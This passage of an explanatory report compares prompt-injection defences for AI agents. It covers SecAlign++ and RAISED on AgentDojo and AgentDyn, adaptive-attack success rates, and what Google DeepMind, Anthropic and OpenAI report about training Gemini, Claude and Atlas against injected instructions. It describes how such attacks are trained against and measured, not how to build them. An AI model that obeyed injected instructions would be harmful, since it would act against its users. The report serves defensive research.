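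The table shows results, in percentages, for Gemma 4 12B on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn's tasks often require following instructions in outside text. Dhouib and colleagues call the Meta-SecAlign method SecAlign++.

| Defence | AgentDojo, clean tasks | AgentDojo, successful attacks | AgentDyn, clean tasks | AgentDyn, successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
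| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |

SecAlign++ and RAISED both stopped nearly all attacks, but SecAlign++ reduced success on clean tasks by 7 points on AgentDojo and 16 on AgentDyn. The harm depends on the model and the task. On Nemotron 3 Nano, neither defence lowered the AgentDojo score. On a separate set of office tasks, SecAlign++ raised Gemma's score from 55.9% to 66.0%, a larger gain than with RAISED.

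The attacks in these tests were not tailored to the defence. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker refines against the defended model, are harder to stop. In a single-turn test, a strong adaptive attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign's 70B model 47.1% of the time, compared with 98.1% without the defence.

### What the AI companies report

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on simulated tool-use conversations containing injections. For fine-tuning, the model itself wrote the good responses after receiving an extra warning, and a filter kept only those that carried out the user's request. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 using three kinds of adaptive attack in two scenarios. The average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 42%.

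The training helped with new tools but much less with new attacks. On 1,799 prompts that combined old attacks with tools absent from the defence training, attack success fell from 92% to 18%. In a calendar scenario that was also absent from training, one newly adapted attack still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Adding a written warning reduced this to 6.2%. The same warning had held attack success against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so most of the protection here came from the warning. All three attack methods had also supplied training examples, so the tests give little evidence about entirely different methods.

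Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of usefulness. Their evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored as well as other leading models on LMArena, where people compare chatbot answers. They give no results for the same model without the attack training, or for ordinary agent tasks. The problem Li and Zhao found would be easy to miss in such a comparison.

In November 2025, Anthropic described using reinforcement learning to reward Claude for recognising and refusing prompt injections in simulated web pages. In its browser tests, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with additional safeguards. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an outside benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on the same model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63%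 with a hundred.

OpenAI trains its Atlas browser agent against a separate model that learns to find new attacks. The company then trains the next version of the agent on the attacks that work. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives no success rates for attacks or ordinary tasks, and it describes prompt injection as unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

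Results improved in 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in its original browser evaluation worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra classifiers. That evaluation dates from the product's pilot, so it is a weaker test of new attacks than the Gray Swan benchmark. These results compare different models, so they cannot show how much of the improvement came from training on attacks and how much from greater general ability.
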